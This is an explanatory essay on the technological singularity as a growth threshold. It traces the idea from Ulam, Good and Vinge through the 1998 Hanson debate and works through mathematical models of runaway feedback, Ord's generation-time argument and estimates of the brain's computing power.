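# The technological singularity as a threshold, and rival explanations of past jumps in economic growth

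## What does it mean to call the singularity a threshold?

The technological singularity is a proposed break in history at which technical progress becomes far faster or, in some accounts, stops being predictable. In most versions, artificial intelligence is the cause, because once machines can do the work of improving machines, each improvement should speed up the next. Some writers treat the break as a threshold, meaning that progress has been limited by one quantity and the pattern of growth will change when that quantity passes a certain level. The best-known proposed threshold is computing power equal to that of a human brain. Economists and historians have explained earlier breaks in similar ways, above all the Industrial Revolution, which some of them trace to a fall in the cost of moving goods or sending information.

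### The origin of the word

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, a pioneer of the electronic computer. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making in how people live. He wrote that history seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, cites the passage as an early example of the idea. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Ulam did not say what in human history would break down in this way, or name any cause besides the acceleration.

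In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good described what could cause a singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. His argument does not depend on progress already accelerating. Technology could improve slowly for centuries and then suddenly speed up once somebody built a machine of the required ability.

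Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, began speaking about a singularity in the 1980s and set out the idea at a NASA symposium in 1993. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. It linked the name to a "precise cause", the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and Vinge expected the technical means to exist within thirty years. The essay also described the singularity as a point where people must discard their old models of the world. Vinge's metaphor was therefore partly about the forecaster, whereas Ulam's remark was about human affairs and Good's argument was about invention. Vinge later explained that he had borrowed the word from general relativity, where it marks the place at which a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed.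 His use of the word didn't require anything to become infinite, and he agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably its greatest weakness.

### Three claims under one name

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pulled these strands apart in a 1998 comment on Vinge, which Brin and his fellow commentators reprinted in a 2013 anthology. Bostrom found at least three distinct things that writers called the singularity:

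- **Verticality:** a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** a point in time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If machines surpassed people and progress became nearly vertical, but people could still forecast events fairly well, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but thought it worth settling so that people would not misunderstand each other.

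Some of these claims could also turn out to be true while others are false. Bostrom imagined a world with mature nanotechnology, meaning machines that build almost anything molecule by molecule, but without superintelligence. He expected very fast progress there but no singularity, because people would still need years to design the complicated things the machines could build. The claim of unpredictability troubled him most, because anyone who believed that nothing could be known about the world after the singularity would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. He thought some predictions would still be possible. Economics could still describe how competing agents behave, and designers who chose a superintelligence's values would determine much of what came after, provided they made no serious mistake in building it.

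Vinge replied that Verticality was only a "plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He kept his strong intuition about Unpredictability but fell back on a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and harder to understand. By 2009 the term was still unsettled, and Sandberg listed nine meanings. The three main groups among them were accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. Another of the nine was progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which he noted few if any people think plausible.

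### Thresholds, horizons and steady acceleration

Under the steady-acceleration reading, no moment is special, because a quantity that doubles every two years does so before and after any date. Its graph appears to turn upward at a knee, but the knee's position depends on the vertical scale and doesn't mark a change in how the quantity grows.

The location of a prediction horizon depends on who is looking. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators in the collection by Brin and others, preferred the phrase "Concept Horizon" because such a horizon refers to an observer, has many possible points of entry, and has a position that always eludes the person approaching it. He thought the horizon had already arrived for most people, since they could not follow the development of their own civilisation. An economy could pass such a horizon without growing any faster.

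A threshold is a level of some variable in a system, past which the system behaves differently whether or not anyone foresaw the change. The date of crossing depends on how fast the variable is moving. The closest item in Sandberg's list is the phase transition, a shift to a new form of organisation. He also quotes a passage that treats the infinity in some growth equations as an idealisation and as the sign of a "critical point", where one regime abruptly gives way to another.

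Machine intelligence could pass human intelligence without crossing a threshold, as in a simple model that Sandberg takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the model, human intelligence stays fixed at X while machine intelligence grows linearly, Y(t) = a + bt, and reaches the human level at t = (X − a)/b. People are assumed to be poor at telling apart minds far below their own, so the machines' apparent intelligence grows like e^(a+bt). Observers therefore see almost no progress for a long time, then a startling leap near the human level. The leap is only apparent, because the machines' actual rate of improvement, b, is the same before and after the crossing. The crossing becomes a threshold only if reaching the human level changes the machines' growth, for instance because they take over their own design and b increases.

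### Some terms, with a kiln and a bakery

A **critical value** is a level at which the behaviour of a whole system changes. A dry clay pot fired at 300 °C will turn back to mud in water, however long the firing lasts. If the temperature keeps rising smoothly, by about 600 °C the water locked inside the clay's crystals has escaped, and the pot can never turn back to mud.

A **limiting variable** is the quantity that holds growth back most at a given time. A bakery with one oven and ten bakers gains little from an eleventh baker and a great deal from a second oven. Once it has enough ovens, the limiting variable becomes bakers or flour. In Bostrom's nanotechnology example, the limiting variable changes from manufacture to design. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) describes an economic model with a similar change, between a slow mode of growth, where people's impatience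 to consume limits returns on investment, and a fast mode, where the world's wealth limits how much there is to invest.

**Doubling time** is the time a growing quantity takes to double. At a steady growth rate r it equals ln 2 / r, or roughly 0.69 / r, so savings at 2 per cent interest double in about 35 years and savings at 7 per cent in about 10. A **growth transition** is a lasting change in the economy's growth rate, and therefore in its doubling time. An inheritance paid into a savings account raises the balance at once, but only a higher interest rate shortens the doubling time. Writers on the singularity often confuse a one-off rise in output with a growth transition. The economist Robin Hanson used this distinction against Vinge in 1998, arguing that a one-off gain in the speed of thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper once, which raises output once, and growth may then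 continue at its old rate. The past transitions usually cited, to farming and to industry, were changes of rate. Bostrom, in his later book *Superintelligence*, calculates that another of similar size would have the world economy doubling about every two weeks.

### The debate of 1998

Hanson had set up the exchange in which Bostrom, Chislenko and Vinge took part. He complained that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine a single version of it closely. So he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and thirteen did, according to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. I. J. Good was invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to the comments, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join in on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

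In his answer, Vinge admitted that his scenarios did not agree with one another, and he returned to the two claims he called his starting place. The first was that the creation of superhuman intelligence appears plausible if technical progress continues for another few years. The second was that superhuman intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

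Hanson conceded in a 7 September post, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, that this was hard to argue with, and turned to speed. Vinge expected very rapid change because faster minds run simulations of the world faster. Hanson read this as a claim that progress speeds up with the processors doing the thinking. Two facts counted against the claim as he read it. Progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become enormously faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

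One reply on the list suggested, in effect, that primitive computers do little for progress and that there might be a threshold of computing power the world had not yet reached. That may well have been right, but nobody said how much computing power would be enough, so no amount of disappointing growth could count against the idea. Hanson had a similar problem with how fast growth had to be. He was willing to suppose that computers would come to supply most of the world's thinking and keep improving at their usual pace, in which case the economy might double every two years or so, but he could not tell whether that was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind.

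Vinge's defenders also wanted more precision. Yudkowsky, whom Hanson quotes in a post of 11 September, thought Vinge's view was correct but said that debate required a specific model with assumptions people could challenge. Yudkowsky wanted to discuss the singularity as a future fact about the Earth, whoever had described it. Hanson answered that he had picked one man's concept to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". On 16 September Hanson gave up, having decided that he had been wrong to think Vinge's concept specific enough for a focused critical discussion. As far as he could see, the concept meant that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Vinge's opinions about when and how fast were not part of it, and Vinge did not care to defend them. Two days later Hanson was still asking why, if so many technologists believed in a strong singularity, he could find no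 coherent published analysis of it.

The verdict that the concept was too loose to test is fair to the two statements but slightly unfair to Vinge, who had offered some signs to watch for. Vinge suggested that if the singularity were approaching, the most effective research organisations would stop running short of scientists and engineers, and lasting technological unemployment would appear. He also sketched a future in which the singularity never comes, because the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware would then add the same fixed amount, so even exponential growth in computing would produce slow, even improvement with no break. He did not claim that this rule was true. Both the signs and the rule could be checked, but Vinge gave no figures for how much of each would settle the matter.

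Usage has not become more precise since. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he described the singularity's arrival in the present tense that July. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in December he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders adds that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, so nobody can say which of the three statements was wrong.

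### What a complete threshold account contains

To be open to test, a threshold account needs four things.

1. **The variable.** It has to be something people can measure, with a reason for thinking that it, and not something else, is holding growth back. Chislenko warned that enthusiasts tend to pick whatever is about to peak: population, then energy, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. Vinge accepted the warning but thought computing had a better claim than its predecessors, because of its plausible connection with superhuman intelligence.

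2. **The critical value.** Somebody has to state it before the crossing, at least to within a range. Otherwise "not yet" answers every objection.

3. **The mechanism.** This explains why growth should change at that value and not at half or ten times it. Chislenko again supplies the cautionary case. If people can model the mind of a small insect today, and in forty years have a million times the memory and speed, more hardware by itself will give them "a lot of very fast insects".

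4. **The observable change.** After the crossing something must look different, such as a shorter doubling time for world output, and it must be possible to look and not find it.

Firing clay in a kiln meets four requirements for a threshold: a variable (temperature), a critical value (about 600 °C), a mechanism (water escapes from the crystals) and an observable change (the pot survives soaking). Vinge's two statements include a variable without a unit (intelligence) and a rough critical value (the human level), and Good's argument can supply a mechanism. They don't specify a measurable change, because nobody has a scale for how understandable progress is. Of Bostrom's three claims, an economist could have measured only Verticality, which Vinge had reduced to a side effect. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) names intelligence and energy as the "fundamental limiters on human progress",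 but he gives no level of either at which growth should change.

Explanations based on computing power, transport costs or communication costs have to meet the same four requirements. The mechanism is usually the hardest to supply, because these variables all change gradually, and a gradual cause does not ordinarily have an abrupt effect.

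## How can gradual change in one variable cause an abrupt change in growth?

A gradual cause can have an abrupt effect in at least three ways, which writers on the singularity often conflate. One shortage can ease until a different shortage limits growth instead. Separate pieces can connect into one network. Growth can also feed on itself so strongly that it accelerates without limit. On a graph of output against time, the first looks like a kink, the second like a jump, and the third like a curve that approaches infinity at a definite date.

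### Kinks

Suppose a bakery's output is limited by its ovens or its flour, whichever allows fewer loaves. The ovens can bake 500 loaves a day, and their capacity grows by 10 per cent a year. The daily flour supply is enough for 1,000 loaves and grows by 1 per cent a year. For about eight years the bakery's output grows at 10 per cent. Then the ovens can bake more loaves than the flour allows, and growth drops to 1 per cent, although neither oven capacity nor the flour supply changed suddenly.

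When two inputs each grow steadily, a kink of this kind is always a slowdown, because the input that ends up scarce is the slower-growing one. Easing a bottleneck speeds up growth only if something raises the scarce input above its previous trend (a much cheaper oven, for example), and only until the next shortage limits growth.

An upward kink requires two methods that can replace each other. If bakers make 1,000 loaves by hand and machines make 10, with handmade output growing at 1 per cent a year and machine output at 30 per cent, the total grows at only about 1.3 per cent at first. After 18 years the machines make as many loaves as the bakers, and ten years later the total is growing at about 28 per cent. Again, neither method has changed suddenly. Whether an automated economy resembles this bakery or the earlier one depends on how easily machine work can replace human work.

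### Jumps

Suppose a government builds roads between randomly chosen pairs of villages in a country with a million villages. After 250,000 roads, the largest group of connected villages contains a few dozen. After 550,000 roads, it contains about 176,000, and after 750,000 it contains about 583,000. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1960 that the critical value is an average of one road per village, which here means 500,000 roads because each road connects two villages. Below that value, a traveller exploring outwards finds on average less than one new village from each village reached, so the journey soon ends, whereas above it the journey can go on almost indefinitely.

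The government built roads at a steady pace, but the market open to a typical trader grew from a handful of villages to more than half the country. The economist Morgan Kelly used this mechanism to model how transport links could set off growth. On its own, however, the mechanism raises output only once. Once nearly every village is connected, more roads bring few new customers, and growth will stay faster only if something else sustains it, such as large markets encouraging more invention.

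### Runaway feedback

In feedback, the thing that grows helps to produce its own growth. The standard equation is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the growing quantity, such as technical knowledge or the ability of AI systems, and dA/dt is its gain per year. The constant k scales the gain, and r measures how strongly the gain depends on the current level of A. With r = 0, the gain is the same every year and A rises in a straight line. With r = 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain, as with compound interest. With r = 2, doubling A quadruples it.

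Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of kA^(r−1), so r = 1 is the critical value. As A rises, the growth rate falls if r is below 1, stays constant if r is 1, and rises if r is above 1. Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, this factor is less than one, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The table shows what happens to a quantity that starts out growing at 3 per cent a year.

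| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.6 years | 39.1 years | 55.2 years | never |
| 1 | 23.1 years | 23.1 years | 23.1 years | never |
| 1.5 | 19.5 years | 13.8 years | 9.8 years | 67 years |
| 2 | 16.7 years | 8.3 years | 4.2 years | 33 years |

The last column comes from the formula 1/((r−1) × 0.03). Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove more generally that the formula gives the latest possible date at which any quantity growing at least as fast as the equation specifies becomes infinite. They also show that the quantity cannot become infinite when r is 1 or less and k stays within bounds. Even with r = 2, A grows only tenfold in the first 30 of the 33 years.

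The critical value in this equation is r = 1. No level of A is a threshold, because the curve steepens smoothly from the start. A threshold explanation that relies on feedback must therefore include a reason why r rises from below 1 to above 1.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes one way this could happen, starting from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones. In Jones's model, progress depends on the number of researchers, L, and on existing technology, A:

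dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

The constant δ measures how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work when many people do research at once. The positive number β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows in percentage terms. But if AI systems do the research, and A is the efficiency with which they use their computers, every improvement in A has the same effect as adding researchers. For a fixed stock of computers, the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β, and the percentage growth rate rises without limit if λ is larger than β.

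In these terms, Good's intelligence explosion is a change in the exponent that happens when machines take over the research. Whether the new exponent would exceed 1 depends on λ and β, whose sizes the argument does not establish.

### The halving argument

The idea that computers would speed up their own improvement is older than these models. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, took the cost of computing to halve every four years through the work of human computer scientists. He reasoned that once there was an artificial community as large as the human one, the halving time would itself halve, to two years. Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, wrote this as an equation for c, the size of the combined community:

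dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and a is 0.1733, which gives the four-year halving when c is 1. As c grows, the squared term dominates, so the equation is approximately the runaway case r = 2. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community, and c reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

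Yudkowsky (1996) put the argument in its shortest form in a message to the Extropians list. Computing power doubles every two years (Moore's law). If the researchers are themselves computers, it doubles every two years of their subjective time. Once their speed has doubled, they do the next two years' work in one calendar year, and the two years' work after that in six months. The steps of 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 years and so on add up to 4, so computing power goes to infinity four years after computer researchers match human ones. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) points out that, if the argument is valid, Moore's law predicts its own breakdown through acceleration instead of the usually expected slowdown.

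Hanson had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky replied that recursive Moore's law could outrun any task, however its difficulty scaled. This claim is too strong, because the series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of subjective work. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, calendar steps shrink by a quarter instead of a half, and the whole series takes eight years. If each takes twice as much work, every step lasts two years and growth is exponential. If each takes more than twice as much, every step lasts longer than the one before and progress slows down.

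In September 1998 Hanson used historical evidence to dispute a later statement of the argument. He could not tell whether Yudkowsky meant that the pace of hardware progress depended on all the thinking in the world or only on the thinking devoted to computer research. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling times of computer hardware had not changed in step with it. As far as he knew, they also had not shortened in proportion to the number of people working on hardware over the previous half-century, though he asked if anyone had figures. He doubted that doubling the number of researchers the next year would halve the doubling time.

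Yudkowsky replied the same day that the passage was meant to introduce positive feedback, not to make a technical argument for explosive growth. He agreed that the scenario was implausible as it stood, because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still thought it understated the case, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought.

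Hanson's evidence counts against the assumption of constant work per doubling. If doublings kept to a steady schedule while the workforce grew, each doubling took more work than the last. But the evidence doesn't show that the increase was large enough to stop the series from converging. For example, a workforce that grew by 10 per cent during each two-year doubling would imply only 10 per cent more work each time, and the series would then add up to about 4.4 years. The effect of adding researchers is also an imperfect guide to the effect of speeding them up, because a crowd of researchers duplicates effort in a way that one researcher working at double speed does not.

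Damien Sullivan, in another post that Hanson reprinted, observed that the feedback already existed, since engineers used each generation of chips to design and simulate the next. He saw no reason why automating the remaining human work should make growth explosive instead of exponential.

### Moravec's equations

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to work out what would happen as computers gradually took over the human share. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed. He assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed by a fixed factor, so V = e^W, and considered three cases:

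- **People do all the research.** Knowledge grows steadily, dW/dt = 1, and speed grows exponentially, V = e^t. This is the usual Moore's law.
- **Computers do all of it.** Knowledge grows at a rate set by computer speed, dW/dt = V. The solution is V = −1/t, which reaches infinity at t = 0.
- **Both contribute.** Here dW/dt = 1 + V, and V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which also reaches infinity at t = 0.

In the mixed case, growth looks like the ordinary Moore's law for a long time because the computers' contribution is tiny. The contributions of computers and people become equal when V = 1, and in the solution, this happens exactly one old doubling time before the singularity. If speed used to double every two years, observers would see roughly familiar progress until quite late, and the singularity would come two years after the computers' contribution matched people's. Of the early models, this one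 shows most clearly how a gradual cause can have an abrupt effect without any sudden event.

Moravec thought V = e^W was surely too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a larger store takes more computation. He tried weaker assumptions and was surprised that they could still produce a singularity. When speed grew only as the square of knowledge, V = W², the curve still reached infinity in a finite time. It became an exponential only when speed grew in direct proportion to knowledge, V = W.

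These results show that an infinity is hard to avoid in a model with continuous feedback and even moderately increasing returns. They provide little evidence about whether computer research really works this way.

### Ord's result: the loop takes time

In Moravec's model, computers use each gain in speed immediately, while in Yudkowsky's series the researchers keep their old speed until a doubling is complete. If computers do all the research and the initial doubling time is two years, speed reaches infinity in about 2.9 years with continuous improvement and in four years with stepwise improvement. The difference matters much more if the steps can't keep getting shorter, which is the focus of Ord's paper.

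Ord begins with continuous growth but replaces A^r with any positive function of A, so that dA/dt = f(A). The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by f(A). Adding up these times, from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity, gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

If the total is finite, the curve reaches infinity at that time. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. It holds for f(A) = A² but fails for f(A) = A and f(A) = A log A. In the last case, the percentage growth rate rises forever, so A outgrows every exponential but remains finite at any given date.

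Moravec (2003) had explored the same border in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. Multiplying x by 1 + log x gave him a double exponential (an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially) with no singularity. Squaring the logarithmic factor restored the singularity. Ord suggests that the double exponential might arise if the number of AI researchers is A and each contributes in proportion to log A, because researchers benefit only weakly from one another's work. In continuous models, though, the range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow.

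When improvement comes in steps, growth can be far faster than any exponential and still not reach infinity in finite time. For example, if A starts at 1 and increases by A² at each step, its next five values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each step lasts a year, A has passed three million after five years but is still finite. The continuous equation with the same rule would have reached infinity after one year.

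Ord calls the time taken to go once round the feedback loop the **generation time**. If every generation takes at least a month, at most 120 fit into ten years. A starts finite and each generation adds a finite amount, so A is still finite after ten years, however large the gains become. The same reasoning works for any period and any minimum generation time. Even if improvement is otherwise smooth, a delay has the same effect: when today's progress depends on the abilities AI had a fixed time ago, growth can be faster than exponential, but A cannot become infinite in a finite time.

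Generation time differs from doubling time, though the two are easily confused. Suppose every generation takes one year, and successive generations improve A by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time is a year in the first generation, then six months, three months and six weeks. The doubling times shrink as in the halving series, but each generation still takes a year, so the dates of successive generations do not converge on a finite date.

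For a singularity, generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet this requirement, which Ord names the Zeno condition. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 do not, because their sum grows without limit. The gains must also add up to more than any finite amount, but they can be small. Ord compares two loops:

- In one loop, generation times shrink as 1/n and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. There is no singularity, despite the enormous gains.
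- In the other, generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth generation adds only 1/n. There is a singularity.

The halving argument meets both conditions in theory. If each doubling took at least one month, successive doublings would take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 years, then one month each. Growth would be faster than exponential for nearly four years, then exponential at twelve doublings a year.

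The theorem cannot settle how firm such a minimum would be, because that is a judgement about engineering. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains from that alone to run out soon if the model stays the same. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, adds that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily shorten the next, and that checking improvements may require more resources over time.

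If generation times have a minimum and each generation improves A by a fixed proportion, Ord expects the explosion to go through several phases. Growth starts at the steady exponential rate of human research, accelerates as automation shortens the loop, settles into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and finally levels off as A nears a limit. The change from human speed to machine speed would be a growth transition even though growth never becomes infinite. It could also be dangerous. Ord notes that a simple tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

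Ord's analysis also implies that an approaching singularity would be hard to recognise. Whether growth blows up depends on how the loop behaves at every future level of A, so measurements over a limited range can't show whether it will. Monthly growth that rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent would be faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity if that pattern continued. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

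### What does an infinity in a model mean?

Solomonoff thought infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations stop being valid, but he still found his own useful. He expected the scientific community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years before the infinity.

Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, went further and treated the date at which a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity as informative. A real quantity can't become infinite, so its pattern of growth must change before that date. They cited a famous curve fitted to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026, and noted that falling fertility had already begun to break the trend. They thought writers such as Kurzweil had dismissed finite-time singularities too quickly by taking the infinity literally.

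The inference is sound if the path is hyperbolic, but the evidence for that is weaker. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined six long records of progress in data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which began in the nineteenth century. It could reject a plain exponential for all six, but could not choose between a hyperbola and an exponential with a single kink. The kinked curve did slightly better in five of the six cases on a standard score that penalises extra parameters. Unlike a hyperbola, a kinked exponential has no date by which anything must change. Even when a hyperbola was assumed, the estimated dates were too uncertain to use.

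A forced change of regime also differs from the change that singularity writers usually predict. Nothing can keep up with a curve heading for infinity, so leaving it always means falling below it. Growth may then slow down, stop or settle into a fast exponential, and the equation doesn't determine which. Sandberg describes a model of cities in which growth heads for infinity, runs short of resources and would end in collapse unless an innovation lifts the limit. Each innovation starts a new cycle, but the cycles get shorter as the city grows, so innovations must come ever faster. If inventing something takes a minimum time, an innovation will eventually come too late.

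Some economists have ruled out any growth equation that leads to infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg objects that a model needn't hold forever to describe the present well. Ord similarly argues that a hyperbola might fit for only a few years and yet cover a very large range of abilities, if most of the growth happened in those years.

Some infinities are also harmless results of the choice of scale. A machine's average time between failures goes to infinity when it stops failing, while its success rate only reaches 100 per cent. Ord warns that the time horizon from the AI evaluator METR, which measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, is somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on that kind of task, but the system might still fail at other kinds.

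### Is it like water boiling?

Physics has well-understood cases of gradual causes with abrupt effects. Water heated steadily at sea level stays liquid up to 100 °C, then turns to steam that fills about 1,600 times the space. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) applies this comparison to growth curves and is the source of the "critical point" passage that Sandberg quotes. Perfectly sharp transitions require an infinitely large system, and in a finite one the change is more gradual. Johansen and Sornette use this to explain why population growth peaked in 1970, about eighty years before the singularity in their fitted curve.

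In the road network, the number of roads corresponds to temperature, and the size of the largest connected group to density. Physicists study the same mathematics under the name of percolation.

The analogy with boiling water fits runaway feedback much less well. Water boils at 100 °C no matter when it is heated, whereas a feedback equation reaches infinity at a date that depends on the quantity's starting value. Johansen and Sornette themselves call this a "movable" singularity for that reason. Physicists can also boil and condense water repeatedly, while world history has happened only once. And when a rounded corner is used to explain an eighty-year gap, it is hard to distinguish from a trend that simply ended.

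Finney (2001), in *Phase transitions and Singularities*, called the analogy "somewhat ill-fitting" but drew two possibilities from it. Boiling starts at particular spots in the pan, where bubbles form and grow, so a singularity might begin with a small group and spread. Also, the distinction between liquid and gas disappears at about 374 °C and 218 times normal air pressure, so raising the pressure, then the temperature, and then lowering the pressure can turn water into steam without boiling it. Finney imagined people passing through a singularity just as gradually.

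Sandberg replied that there might be several phases, depending on a species' power over the outside world and its power to redesign itself. A sharp change in one could come long before a sharp change in the other. He also wondered about the heat of transition, the energy needed to move a substance from one phase to another. Boiling away a kilogram of water takes over five times as much energy as warming it from freezing to boiling point, and the water's temperature stays constant while it boils. An economy at its critical value might similarly need much more work before anything changed.

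The boiling point of water depends on pressure, so on a high mountain it is well below 100 °C. A critical value for computing power might similarly depend on the quality of the software, with better programs needing less hardware.

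## Why was human-level computing power taken as the critical value?

Unlike intelligence, computing power is something people can measure. Engineers have records of the speed and price of calculating machines going back to 1900. If a brain is also a kind of computer, it has a speed too, and a forecaster can extend the price curve until it reaches that speed and read off a date. The argument has four steps:

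1. A brain computes, so a fast enough computer with the right program could do whatever a brain does.
2. Computing gets cheaper at a steady rate, so people can estimate when such a computer will become affordable.
3. Machines with human-level intelligence are unlikely before that date and likely soon after it.
4. From then on, machines can do the work of improving machines.

Most people who were trying to build intelligent machines accepted that brains compute. In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge (1993) reports that the participants generally agreed that minds could run on something other than living tissue, but disagreed about how much hardware a mind would need. Most thought computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest machines of 1992 were already within a factor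 of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case those machines might be ten billion times too weak.

The fall in the price of computing power was well documented, though not quite steady. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) plotted how much $1,000 could buy. The amount rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, and by the late 1990s computer performance seemed to be doubling every year. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil also wrote that the doubling time was shrinking, but he dated the start of yearly doubling to 1966.

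The case for human-level computing power as the critical value depends mostly on the claim that intelligent machines would follow soon after the hardware. Moravec's evidence was that the abilities of AI programs had kept pace with the computers running them. At 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), a program could follow a white line in a video image, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. He blamed thirty years of disappointing AI research on a lack of money. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the machines used for AI research stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers had less to spend on each one. He rated 1 MIPS as barely the power of an insect. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, accepted this explanation and concluded that the cause of past failure would disappear once human-level hardware arrived.

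Bostrom also gave reasons to expect faster progress once AI reached human level. Human-level AIs would help build better ones, as Good had argued. Even if nobody improved the program, faster processors would make the AI think twice as fast after 18 months. Engineers might also be able to copy one AI's skills into another without repeating the training.

### How fast is a brain?

Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because roboticists had already written programs that do a similar job. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in its patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina's ten million detections a second would take a billion instructions a second. Moravec took the brain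 to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a computer with about a thirtieth of that power. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. The check is weak because nobody had separately measured how much he could apply.

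Sandberg, who commented on Moravec's article alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, doubted that the retina was typical of the brain. He preferred to scale by the number of neurons, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. This smaller multiplier lowers Moravec's estimate to between 10^12 and 10^13, although Sandberg thought it showed that Moravec's figure was too small. Sandberg's separate estimate, based on signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, was 10^16. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, since evolution can build two small neurons or one twice the size with the same resources. He admitted that the retina might be more or less efficient than the rest of the brain.

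Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power by counting the signals between neurons. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (junctions with other neurons) per neuron, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher and might be much lower, because neurons often fire together in large groups, which suggests that they duplicate each other's work. For a lower bound he used Moravec's estimate of 10^14. The thousandfold difference depends on whether a program can imitate a group of a thousand neurons as a unit or has to simulate each one.

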